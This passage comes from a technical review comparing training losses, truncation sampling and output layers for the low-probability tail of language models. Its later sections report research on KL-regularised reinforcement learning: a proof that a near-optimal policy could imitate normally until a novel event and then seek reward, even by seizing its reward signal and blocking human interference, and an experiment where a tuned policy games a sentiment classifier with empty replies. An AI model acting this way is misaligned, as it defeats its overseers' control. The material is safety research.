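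Another of their experiments suggests that the gains did not come from thinning the tail. On ten smaller translation datasets, models trained with label smoothing, which leaves some probability on every token, averaged 33.91. Fine-tuning them with an unsmoothed Brier loss lowered the average to 33.63. The average rose to 34.49 when the researchers smoothed the Brier loss and added their logarithmic penalty for tokens that had become too improbable, which helps keep the tail from becoming too thin.

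Changing the loss can remove tail tokens altogether if the softmax is also replaced. One replacement, sparsemax, subtracts a threshold from every logit and sets negative results to zero, choosing the threshold so that the rest sum to 1. For logits of 2, 1.5 and 0, it gives probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0, where a softmax gives 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. Shao and colleagues show that the usual sparsemax loss is equivalent to the Brier loss whenever the observed token has a positive probability. If that token has zero probability, the Brier loss has no gradient that could restore it, so training needs the sparsemax loss.

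### Training on the plain probability

Li and colleagues went further and used losses that are not proper scoring rules. They fine-tuned models with the linear loss, which they write as $-p$, and with a log loss that leaves out observed tokens with probability below 0.2. They chose three subjects according to how much a base model had already learned about each, which they measured roughly by averaging the probabilities it gave to the tokens of the training responses.

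| Task and model | Average token probability | Before fine-tuning | Log loss | Log loss, ignoring tokens below 0.2 | $-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 20.2% | 22.7% | 38.2% | 36.5% |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 21.9% | 47.2% | not tested | 45.9% |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 0% | 35.2% | not tested | 0% |

Each puzzle shows a word drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters. The researchers considered such puzzles absent from the pretraining corpus. After training on 40,000 of them with the log loss, Qwen solved about a third of new ones. With $-p$ it solved none, and its score for partial similarity to the right word fell from 45 out of 100 before training to 10.

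The pattern held in other tests. A coding model averaged 77.8% with $-p$ and 74.7% with the log loss. In seven languages rare in training corpora, including Wolof and Zulu, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 13.3% with $-p$ and 16.2% with the log loss.

On general instructions, a judge that corrected for response length preferred the $-p$ model's responses more often as model size increased, from 41% of the time at 3 billion parameters to 50% at 7 billion and 58% at 14 billion. The learning rate and batch size changed along with the model, so size may not explain the whole trend.

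These results arise because the log loss gives much more weight than the alternatives to observed tokens to which the model assigned low probability. In a familiar subject, an unlikely token in a training response is often a slip or an arbitrary choice of wording. Li and colleagues found that most of the log loss's deficit in mathematics came from the least probable tenth of tokens. In an unfamiliar subject, nearly every correct token starts out unlikely, so a loss that gives these tokens little weight prevents the model from learning them.

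The experiment therefore shows a drawback of thinning the tail where a model knows least. It does not show how such a model behaves on inputs that remain unfamiliar after training, because the test puzzles were of the same kind as the training puzzles. A model trained with $-p$ on mathematics might give less probability to junk when it is asked about an obscure village or an unknown disease, or it might become confident in a wrong answer. Li and colleagues recommend using average token probability to choose a loss, but caution that a model can be confident and wrong.

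The mathematics scores may also partly reflect how the researchers sampled answers. They drew 16 samples per problem from the model's distribution without sharpening it. A long solution has many points where the model can pick a bad token, and training with $-p$ makes this less likely by concentrating probability on the leading tokens. Sampling from a log-loss model at a lower temperature might therefore achieve some of the gain over the log loss without retraining. This explanation does not apply to the medical and puzzle tests, where the researchers always took the most likely token.

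### Errors in the training examples

Li and colleagues argue that fine-tuning data often contain mistakes, and that a model trained with the log loss copies them too faithfully. To test this, they added a small number of wrong labels to a set of science questions. Qwen2.5-14B answered 82% correctly before fine-tuning. After training on the altered labels, it answered 27% correctly with the log loss and 91.6% with the loss $-p$. With the original labels, the log loss was slightly better, at 95.0% against 93.4%.

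Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, found much less damage when the training responses were long. They fine-tuned models on step-by-step solutions written by another model, using either only those with correct final answers or only those with wrong ones. On mathematics tests, models trained on the wrong solutions were 97.7% as accurate as models trained on the correct ones, averaged over several models and both losses.

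On science, coding and general reasoning, a 4-billion-parameter model using the log loss averaged 37.3% when trained on correct solutions and 38.9% when trained on wrong ones. A solution with a wrong final answer can still contain many sensible steps, unlike a wrong multiple-choice label, which is the whole answer. So mistakes in the data are a stronger argument against the log loss for short answers than for long reasoning.

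Yu and colleagues also found that, in mathematics, training with $-p$ worked better than training with the log loss when the training solutions were simple. But as the solutions became longer and more complex, performance with $-p$ got worse, while models trained with the log loss continued to benefit from them. A familiar subject can evidently still require unfamiliar reasoning, so knowing the subject isn't enough to choose a loss.

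### Brier training in a different kind of model

All the models discussed so far write one token at a time. In *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision*, Jiang, Zang and Yu (2026) applied the Brier loss to a language flow, which refines every position of a text at once. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, or list of numbers. The flow starts with a random vector at each position. At each step, a network estimates token probabilities for every position, averages the token vectors weighted by those probabilities, and moves each position's vector toward its average.

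Developers can train such a network with the log loss on the token probabilities, or with the squared distance between the averaged vector and the correct one. The squared distance can't distinguish between different sets of probabilities that produce the same average. The Brier loss compares the probabilities themselves with the correct token.

Jiang and colleagues started from one trained model with 171 million parameters and continued training with each loss on about 614 million tokens of web text, keeping the token vectors fixed. They then measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average log loss per token, so lower is better. They computed the perplexity of the flow's own output under a separate model, GPT-2 large, and an upper bound on the flow's perplexity on real text.

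| Loss | GPT-2's perplexity on generated text | Bound on perplexity for real text |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 53.6 | 38.4 |
| Squared distance between vectors | 43.7 | 40.4 |
| Brier | 34.9 | 41.6 |

Compared with log-loss training, Brier training made the generated text 0.43 nats per token more predictable to GPT-2 but worsened the bound for real text by 0.08 nats per token, and by 0.18 nats on a second dataset. Similarly, the output of Shao and colleagues' translation model improved while its log score fell. However, another way of calculating the flow's perplexity, which does not give a strict bound, slightly favored Brier training on real web text (27.2, against 28.3 for the log loss).

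Low perplexity on generated text is also an ambiguous sign of quality, because bland or repetitive writing is easy to predict. Jiang and colleagues observed that the trade-off between quality and diversity differed among the losses, and left balancing the two to future work.

### Losses that preserve variety

Some developers change the loss for the opposite reason. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tried to stop fine-tuning from narrowing a model's range of responses. They attribute the narrowing to the model neglecting rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and forgetting alternatives it learned during pretraining.

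To address the first cause, they use the focal loss, $-(1-p)^\gamma\ln p$, which reduces the influence of tokens the model already predicts well. With $\gamma=2$, it multiplies the log loss's gradient by 1.22 when the observed token has a probability of 0.1, but by only 0.03 when that probability is 0.9.

For the second, they use GEM, a method from 2024. Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that GEM is equivalent to applying the log loss to a sharpened copy of the model's distribution. Training makes the sharpened copy match the data, which leaves the model itself flatter than the data. At the optimum, the model's probabilities are proportional to $q_i^{\beta}$, where the $q_i$ are the data's probabilities and $\beta$ is a setting between 0 and 1.

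The table below shows the token probabilities each fine-tuning loss would produce if training continued until they stopped changing. The three tokens have true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model starts from those values.

| Loss | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-p$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Log loss, ignoring tokens below 0.2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Log loss | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
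| Focal loss, $\gamma=2$ | 0.489 | 0.353 | 0.158 |
| GEM, $\beta=0.5$ | 0.473 | 0.334 | 0.193 |

The first two losses remove the rarest token, and the last two make it more common. Neither group separates rare truths from junk. When one alternative dominates, GEM's optimum with $\beta=0.5$ would raise any token's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Klypa and Cherednichenko note that real fine-tuning stops well before this optimum.

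Their own loss, TOFU, multiplies GEM's gradient by the focal loss's weight. In their tests on several model families, ordinary fine-tuning narrowed the range of outputs, while TOFU produced more varied responses and kept their quality high. Because a wider range of responses may include unsafe ones, they also tested the models on harmful requests.

### Which experiments measured the tail

Only the trigram experiment compared the total probability on a known set of words with its true value. Haghtalab and colleagues could do this because they had a complete list of the words in their corpus, but no such list exists for the acceptable continuations of an ordinary sentence.

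Shao et al. and Jiang et al. measured log scores or perplexity on real text. Both measures are sensitive to correct tokens in the tail, but neither shows whether a model puts its remaining probability on gibberish or on reasonable alternatives.

Li and colleagues, like Yu and colleagues, mainly report task scores. Both groups sampled mathematics answers from the full distribution, so junk could lower those scores, but so could ordinary reasoning mistakes. Klypa and Cherednichenko measured the variety and quality of finished responses, which depend on the leading tokens as well as the tail.

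## The case for cutting off the tail at generation

A third approach keeps the log loss and changes only how a program picks tokens from the trained model. Its supporters point out that a program generating text doesn't need to sample the least likely tokens, even though a model scoring existing text must give every token some probability. A zero on an observed token would make the log loss infinite. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) turned this view into an explicit model of the tail in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*.

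### A language model as a smoothed distribution

They treat the model's next-token distribution $p$ as a mixture:

$$p=\lambda q+(1-\lambda)u$$

Here $q$ is the true distribution, $u$ is close to uniform over the whole vocabulary, and $\lambda$ is near 1 but varies with the context. The second term represents the probability that a model spreads across the vocabulary because it has not learned exactly which tokens are impossible. Truncation is meant to undo the mixing by setting the probability of some tokens to zero and rescaling the rest to sum to 1.

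Suppose smoothing never takes more than 20% of the probability, $u$ is exactly uniform, and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. An impossible token then has a probability of at most 0.2/50,000, or 4 in a million. Any token with a higher probability must be a real possibility.

A 5-gram model shows how smoothing can ruin generated text. It predicts each word from the previous four by counting which words followed those four in the corpus. Text sampled from the raw counts is locally coherent. When Hewitt and colleagues smoothed the counts by mixing in a uniform distribution, a passage about a metabolic disorder read normally for a line or so and then turned into unrelated words, among them "Hawking", "Volvo" and "prostate". Once the model picks a word that never followed the previous four, the new history has no counts, so the next word is drawn from the uniform distribution alone and the text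 never recovers. Neural networks generalize from similar histories, so one odd word usually does less harm to their output.

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proves a guarantee that doesn't need the uniform assumption. If a model gives every token at least a fraction $e^{-\delta}$ of its true probability, the possible tokens together hold at least $e^{-\delta}$. That leaves at most $1-e^{-\delta}$ for any impossible token, so a threshold at that level removes them all. In the example above, the model gives every token at least 80% of its true probability, so the guaranteed threshold is 20%, compared with 4 in a million under uniform smoothing. The gap arises entirely because the guarantee allows for all the misplaced probability to fall on one token, while uniform smoothing spreads it evenly. Hewitt and colleagues suggest a threshold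 of 0.0009, which is about 220 times the lower figure and 1/220 of the higher one, so neither argument directly justifies it.

### How small errors add up

In the earlier example, a model put 0.1% of its probability on junk tokens at every position. The damage depends heavily on the length of the text.

| Length in tokens | Chance of at least one junk token | Average share of the text after the first one |
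|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 90% |

To keep 99% of 1,000-token texts clean, the model would have to hold junk to about 0.001% per token.

These figures depend heavily on the sampling temperature. Suppose the 0.1% is spread evenly over 50,000 junk tokens and one good token has the rest. At a temperature of 0.7, the junk share falls to about one in 2 million. At 1.3, it rises to 5.6%, or about one in 18. Truncation should therefore matter much more at high temperatures.

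### What each rule removes

Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, often 0.9 or 0.95. Epsilon sampling keeps every token whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold $\epsilon$. Hewitt and colleagues proposed eta sampling, which lowers the threshold when the distribution is spread out:

$$\eta=\min\left(\epsilon,\ \sqrt{\epsilon}\,e^{-H}\right)$$

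$H$ is the entropy of the model's distribution, and $e^{-H}$ is the probability each token would have in a uniform distribution with the same entropy.

The following invented distribution resembles what might follow the word "The". Top-p uses 0.95, and the other two rules use $\epsilon=0.0009$.

| Tokens | Probability of each | Total | Top-p removes | Epsilon removes | Eta removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
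| 20 common words | 2% | 40% | none | none | none |
| 100 less common words | 0.4% | 40% | none | none | none |
| 200 rare but sensible words | 0.07% | 14% | none | all | none |
| 50,000 junk tokens | 0.00012% | 6% | 83% | all | all |

The sensible words add up to only 94% of the probability, so top-p includes 8,334 junk tokens to reach 95%. Epsilon sampling removes all the junk but also every rare word. The entropy of 5.6 nats lowers eta's threshold to 0.011%, which separates the junk from the sensible words. Eta does well here because the example matches its assumptions, with junk tokens far less probable than any sensible word.

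Top-p has the opposite fault when one token dominates. After "My name", GPT-2, a 2019 language model, gives "is" a probability of 96%. Top-p at 0.95 then allows only "is", while epsilon and eta sampling also allow words such as "was". Top-p's strictness can help with facts, however. After a list of countries and their capitals, top-p kept only the correct capital for the next country, while the other two rules also allowed answers that broke the pattern.

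### Whether cutting improves the text

Hewitt and colleagues tested four truncation rules on GPT-2 using MAUVE, an automatic measure of how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing. Cutting the tail raised the score much more than switching from one rule to another. For the largest version, sampling without a cut scored 0.882, and the four rules scored between 0.939 and 0.944. For a smaller version, truncation raised the score from 0.373 to about 0.92.

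Their human evaluation tested for damage late in a document. Evaluators read the first 35 tokens of a document and the last 70 tokens of each of two continuations, both at least 900 tokens long, and chose the ending that more plausibly belonged to the same document. They preferred eta to top-p by 159 judgments to 118, with 17 ties. In a smaller study, they preferred the human ending to eta's by 53 to 42 and to top-p's by 56 to 43. None of these comparisons included text sampled without a cut, so although they help in choosing between the two rules, they don't show whether either rule is better than no cut.

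Cutting off less of the tail also reduced repetition, because less likely tokens remained available to break the pattern. When a prompt ended with the same phrase repeated several times, GPT-2 large kept repeating it in 47% of continuations with top-p sampling and 26% with the milder eta sampling.

### Rules in use in 2025 and 2026

Top-p remains a standard recommendation. NVIDIA's *deepseek v3 2* page advises a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 for DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model. By default, llama.cpp, a program that runs such models on personal computers, combines top-p at 0.95 with top-k and min-p. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, here 40. Min-p keeps tokens with at least a set fraction of the most probable token's probability, here 5%. In the invented distribution above, min-p would remove every token with a probability below 0.1%, including all the rare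 but sensible words.

Nguyen and colleagues introduced min-p in 2024 and reported better quality and diversity than top-p, especially at high temperatures. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) disputed this in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*. They found that the original paper had left out a third of its human ratings, all of them for sampling without a cut. After correction for multiple testing, only one of 12 comparisons favored min-p. They also tested models of nine sizes and families on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and tried the same number of settings for each rule. Min-p did about as well as the others, although it led on 2 of 12 models under a second prompt format. In a new human study by Nguyen and colleagues, min-p beat the other rules only at temperatures where all the ratings were lower.

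La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested when cutting off the tail helps. Thirteen open models answered 50 mathematics problems and 50 harder multiple-choice questions. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, mostly because their output ran to the length limit or never stated an answer. La Rosa tested truncation on four of these six models, and the best rule for each task brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at 0.7.

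Six models that kept their accuracy gained almost nothing from truncation at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0, the range of most default settings. The largest gain was 3.3 points, though the test had so few questions that the true gain could be up to 9 points. In a further test at higher temperatures, all three models collapsed earlier on the multiple-choice questions, whose answers were about twice as long as those in the other task. Both results are consistent with errors accumulating over the length of an answer, but the two tasks also differ in difficulty, which could explain the earlier collapse.

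Truncation rules that produce different text may still produce equally good answers. In *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) ran min-p and top-p together so that both picked the same token unless the draw fell on a token that only one rule allowed. By 1,024 tokens, 93.5% of the paired texts had diverged. But accuracy differed by at most 2.4 percentage points across the eight pairs of rules for which they measured it.

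### Output layers that give exact zeros

Some researchers would rather have the model itself exclude tokens. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) explains why a softmax can't do this. A softmax yields the distribution that maximizes the sum of average logit and entropy. As a token's probability approaches zero, the entropy gained per unit of added probability grows without limit, so the best distribution never gives a token zero probability. Sparsemax, described in the previous section, replaces the entropy with a quadratic penalty whose slope stays finite, so a token with a low enough logit gets a probability of exactly zero.

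Entmax is a family that connects the two. For $\alpha>1$ its probabilities are

$$p_i=\big[\max\{(\alpha-1)z_i-\tau,\ 0\}\big]^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

with $\tau$ chosen so that they sum to 1. Setting $\alpha=2$ gives sparsemax, and the softmax is the limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1. For the previous section's logits of 2, 1.5 and 0, entmax with $\alpha=1.5$ gives 0.67, 0.33 and 0. *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) trained language models with a matching loss and sampled from them directly, with no added cut. The number of available tokens then varies with the context, according to what the model has learned.

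*Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) reported that sparse models consistently outperformed softmax models in translation and in producing inflected word forms. *Speeding Up Entmax* (2021) notes that sparse layers are much slower than a softmax with vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens, and proposes a faster alternative.

A softmax cannot output exactly zero, but that doesn't explain why the tail holds as much probability as it does, because a wide enough gap between logits makes the tail negligible. An exact zero matters more for later optimization, which cannot raise it. It is also riskier than cutting off the tail at generation, because a developer can switch off top-p to search for a rare correct answer but cannot sample a token to which the model gives zero probability.

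### Good tokens below the threshold

*The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) measured how often truncation would have ruled out the words people wrote. Averaged over five models, top-p at 0.9 excluded about 8% of the human-written tokens in fiction, news and Wikipedia articles. If exclusions were independent, the rule could reproduce fewer than 2% of 50-token human passages. In a separate test with GPT-2, top-k at 10 excluded 42% of content words and 12% of function words such as "of".

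Epsilon and eta sampling did better, excluding 4.2% and 5.3% of human tokens at their mildest settings. For most rules, the share of human tokens excluded was close to the share of probability removed. This fits poorly with the smoothing model. If the removed probability were mostly on junk tokens, people would have chosen the removed tokens much less often than the language model would, unless the language model also gave too little probability to the good tokens among them. Commonly used thresholds evidently remove a lot of legitimate text along with the junk.

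No threshold can keep a good token while removing a bad one that has a higher probability under the model. Finlayson and colleagues developed a method that partly avoids this problem. A model's last layer computes tens of thousands of logits from a much shorter list of numbers, about 700 to 1,200 in their tests, so it cannot produce every possible distribution. Their method identifies tokens that might have received probability only because of this restriction. In a toy example with token probabilities of 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17, it rejects the token at 0.33 and keeps the one at 0.17. The gains in practice were small. Human judges preferred its text to text from eta sampling by 43% to 38% at one setting and by 48% to 47% at another.

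### When the whole distribution is wrong

Truncation relies on the model ranking good tokens above bad ones, and the model is least certain to do this on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose someone asks when an obscure village was founded, and the model gives 40% to a wrong year and 0.05% to the right one. Epsilon sampling with a cutoff of 0.09% removes the right year and makes the wrong one more likely. If the model instead gives 0.2% to each of 500 years, epsilon, eta and min-p sampling keep them all, and the output is a fluent sentence with a random year.

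Another weakness of eta sampling is that it lowers its threshold when entropy is high, on the assumption that the model has estimated such distributions well. Hewitt and colleagues say this is probably their most tenuous assumption, and defend it with contexts such as "The", where the model has seen many different continuations. But entropy can also be high because the model has learned little about the context, and eta sampling then admits more of the tail where the model's estimates are worst.

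### Cutting the tail during reinforcement learning

Cutting off the tail at generation leaves it in the model, where reinforcement learning can raise tail tokens above the threshold. By the formula for a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, a reward advantage of only $4.5\beta$ over other tokens raises a token's probability from 0.00001 to 0.0009, and epsilon sampling no longer removes it.

Developers can also cut off the tail during reinforcement learning. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) restricted the model to a top-p set of tokens, which it recalculated periodically as the model changed. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cut the tail for numerical reasons. The fast software that samples responses and the precise software that computes gradients give slightly different probabilities, and rare tokens can have the largest relative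 errors. Removing tokens with less than about 2 millionths of the leading token's probability made training more stable. A token with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would survive that cut, so the cut offers little protection against reinforcing rare bad behavior.

A stricter cut risks losing tokens that help a model reason. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which can start a new line of reasoning, share the low-probability range with irrelevant words such as "cost", though the useful words have higher probabilities on average. The researchers treated tokens below 2% of the leading token's probability as noise and protected the remaining rare tokens from being trained away. On five mathematics benchmarks, a 14-billion-parameter model averaged 60.2%, compared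 with 57.4% without the protection and 50.4% with an entropy bonus. When they protected rare tokens without filtering out the noise, training collapsed.

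## The case for a model that withholds probability when unsure

A softmax spreads all its probability over the vocabulary even when the input is unlike anything in the training data, and a truncation rule only moves that probability onto fewer tokens. The fourth approach lets a model leave some probability unassigned and ask a person to decide. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a KL penalty toward an ordinary base model cannot reliably restrain a capable optimizer, but that a penalty toward a more cautious model could.

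In this setting, the base model imitates a trusted person, and reinforcement learning then maximizes an imperfect reward while staying close to the base model. "Trusted" means only that the person would avoid the specific outcomes the developer worries about. A good predictor of this person must still give some probability to acts the person would never do, because in a new situation the data don't rule them out. Reinforcement learning can exploit that probability. The danger is greatest for simple behavior, because a predictor that favors simple explanations is slow to rule it out, and a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward can have a very short description.

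### Close to the model but far from the person

Training with the log loss reduces the KL divergence from the person to the model, and a KL penalty limits the divergence from the tuned policy to the model. Cohen and colleagues show with a one-line counterexample that neither limits the divergence from the tuned policy to the person.

Suppose the person never performs a certain act, the model gives it a probability of 0.5%, and the tuned policy is identical to the model.

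| Divergence | Nats |
|---|---|
| From the person to the model | 0.005 |
| From the tuned policy to the model | 0 |
| From the tuned policy to the person | infinite |

The first two numbers can be as small as we like without changing the third. The tuned policy could also perform the act much more than 0.5% of the time. Even if it did so every time, it would be only $\ln 200$, or 5.3 nats, from the model.

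Limiting total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any outcome, instead of KL divergence would make matters worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that an optimizer under such a limit raises the probability only of reward-maximizing actions, even if the base model matches the person exactly. With a limit of 0.01, it could about 1% of the time take an action the person would never take. A finite KL divergence from an exact copy of the person would rule that action out, so the weakness they describe in KL limits comes from the base model's imperfect knowledge.

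### A program that waits for something new

Their main theorem is about an idealized predictor called Solomonoff induction. It considers every computer program that could be generating the person's actions and gives a program of $\ell$ bits a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$. As data arrive, it shifts weight toward the programs that predicted them best. Its prediction, $\xi$, is the weighted average of the programs' predictions. The complexity $K$ of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.

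Let $E$ be an event that a program can recognize from the history $h$, and suppose it has just happened for the first time. Let $U$ be the function that the optimizer maximizes, and let $v$ be any expected value below the best achievable. Then there is a policy $\pi$ that achieves more than $v$ and satisfies

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)<\big[d+K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi(h))\big]\ln 2$$

where $d$ is a constant. (The published statement divides by $\ln 2$, but the proof gives this tighter limit.) The divergence covers all the agent's remaining actions. In words, once something simple and unprecedented has happened, a nearly optimal policy lies within a fixed distance of the imitator, no matter how careful the person was.

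The last term in the brackets, which is the hardest to interpret, is the complexity of the product of the target value and the probability that $\xi$ gave to the history. Because we can choose $v$ freely, we can round this product down to a power of two, which has a short description and loses at most half of the achievable value. Getting closer to the optimum takes a few more bits.

The proof takes any program in the mixture and adds an instruction to behave as before until $E$ happens, then search for a policy with high reward and follow it. The instruction takes $\Delta$ bits, where $\Delta$ is the sum in the brackets, so the modified program has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's prior weight. The two programs make identical predictions until $E$ happens, so data from before $E$ can't change the ratio between their weights.

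We can modify every program in the mixture this way, so when $E$ first happens, the modified programs hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight. They all predict the same reward-seeking policy $\pi$, so the imitator gives every later sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times its probability under $\pi$. The log of the ratio of $\pi$'s probability to the imitator's is therefore at most $\Delta\ln 2$, and so is its average under $\pi$, which is the KL divergence.

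If the added instruction took 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, the limit would be 693 nats. Even an allowance of 0.001 nats per action adds up to that after 693,000 actions. An agent with a fixed lifetime allowance could imitate the base model exactly, using none of the allowance, until a suitable event occurred, and then use it all.

The theorem shows that a KL limit permits such a policy, but training might never find it. How bad the policy would be depends on the reward. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that can secure the maximum reward permanently only by taking control of the reward signal and preventing people from interfering.

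Solomonoff induction is impossible to compute, but some researchers defend using it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded prediction. They argue that if it fails, developers whose systems are becoming more careful and open-minded should worry.

### Why more data help so slowly

The limit does not depend directly on the amount of training data. More data help only because more of the simple events will already have appeared in them, so the next unprecedented event takes longer to describe.

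Even after a large amount of data, some events with short descriptions have not yet happened. One example is "the agent has now taken exactly 10 million actions", which becomes true only once. If the data already extend past that point, 100 million is about as easy to describe. Cohen and colleagues use events of this kind to prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, it eventually grows more slowly than the logarithm of the amount of data, or the logarithm of that logarithm.

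The simplest future event may come long after the agent's lifetime, so the result overstates how easily an agent could find one in time. But there are usually nearer events that are almost as simple. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous training sets.

### The teacher who stopped talking

In the accompanying experiment, Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model, played a student in a written conversation. The teacher was a second policy that made learned adjustments to Mixtral's logits. Its reward was the sentiment of the student's replies, which a small classifier scored from 0 to 1. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

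A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune, so Cohen and colleagues gave the teacher a KL budget for the whole conversation. The network's design enforced this budget, which increased gradually during training to 10 or 20 nats. They trained three policies with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward.

With 20 nats, the teacher used much of its budget early in the conversation to send empty replies. The student then sent empty replies too, and the classifier scored each one as neutral, at 0.5. By then Mixtral itself predicted more empty replies, so continuing the pattern used almost none of the budget. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more replies and therefore more reward. With 10 nats, the teacher moved toward empty replies but could not fully enforce the pattern.

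GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations and usually preferred the less optimized one.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat policy vs. base model | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10-nat policy vs. base model | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20-nat policy vs. 10-nat policy | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

With a budget of 10 nats, tuning can make a behavior that starts at 1 in 22,000 occur every time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the tuned policy was further from human behavior than from Mixtral, as in the counterexample.

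They then doubled the length of the conversations but kept the total budget the same, which halved the average divergence per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Developers who watch only the divergence per token could therefore miss a permanent change in behavior.

The experiment is good evidence that an optimizer can use a small KL budget to switch a model into a different mode, but it supports the theorem only indirectly. It did not test whether behavior that earns nearly maximal reward generally has a short description, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward. The conversations also contained no unprecedented event to trigger the change. And language models tend to continue any repeated pattern, as the GPT-2 tests in the previous section showed, so the result may reflect that more than a general tendency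 to leave some probability on simple behavior.

### Taking the lowest credible probability

The remedy comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, who designed an imitator that asks for help. It ranks its hypotheses about the person by their weight after seeing the data. A hypothesis counts as credible if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and every hypothesis ranked above it. The imitator gives each action $x$ the lowest probability that any credible hypothesis gives it:

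$$\nu_\alpha(x\mid h)=\min_{\nu\ \text{credible}}\nu(x\mid h)$$

When the credible hypotheses disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the person to choose the action.

Here is an example with $\alpha=0.05$ and three possible actions.

| | Weight | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 60% | 70% | 30% | 0% |
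| Hypothesis 2 | 30% | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Hypothesis 3 | 9% | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Hypothesis 4 (not credible) | 1% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary weighted average | | 62.4% | 30.9% | 6.7% |
| Pessimistic imitator | | 50% | 10% | 0% |

The pessimistic imitator asks for help 40% of the time. If hypothesis 1 is true, the person never takes action C. An optimizer constrained to stay close to the weighted average could still take C with certainty at a KL divergence of 2.7 nats, while one constrained to stay close to the pessimistic imitator could not take C at all under any finite KL limit.

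Cohen and colleagues prove the general guarantee in one line. Let $\mu$ be the true distribution of the person's actions. If $\mu$ is among the credible hypotheses, the minimum can never exceed it, so $\nu_\alpha\le\mu$ for every action and every sequence of actions. For any policy $\pi$ at a finite divergence from the imitator,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\nu_\alpha)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\ln\frac{\mu}{\nu_\alpha}\ge 0$$

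The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of its hypotheses assigns. If the person's actual policy is among those hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does, so a policy within $b$ nats of the imitator is also within $b$ nats of the person. Including programs that behave normally until an unprecedented event doesn't break this bound, because adding a hypothesis to a minimum cannot raise an action's probability, as adding one to an average can.

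The guarantee depends on the truth remaining credible, which can fail only if its weight falls below $\alpha$. Let $w(\mu)$ be the truth's prior weight. When the data come from the truth, the expected value of 1 divided by its weight never rises above its starting value, $1/w(\mu)$. By a standard inequality, the chance that the weight ever falls below $\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha/w(\mu)$. For example, if the truth has a prior weight of one in a million, setting $\alpha$ to one in 100 million keeps it credible forever with a probability of at least 99%.

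### How often the model asks for help

An imitator that always asked for help would be safe but useless. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the chance of asking, $\theta_t$ at step $t$, shrinks over time:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\theta_t^3\le|\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w(\mu)}+12\Big)$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible actions. This allows the total number of requests to grow forever. If $\theta_t$ were $1/\sqrt t$, the sum of cubes would be finite, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps.

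They illustrate the method with a simulated travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. Each pick consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and a client quits after seeing strong evidence that the picks reflect someone else's taste. The imitator had about half a million hypotheses, with $\alpha=10^{-14}$. Each of the 20 runs had 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which needed a recommendation. The imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit.

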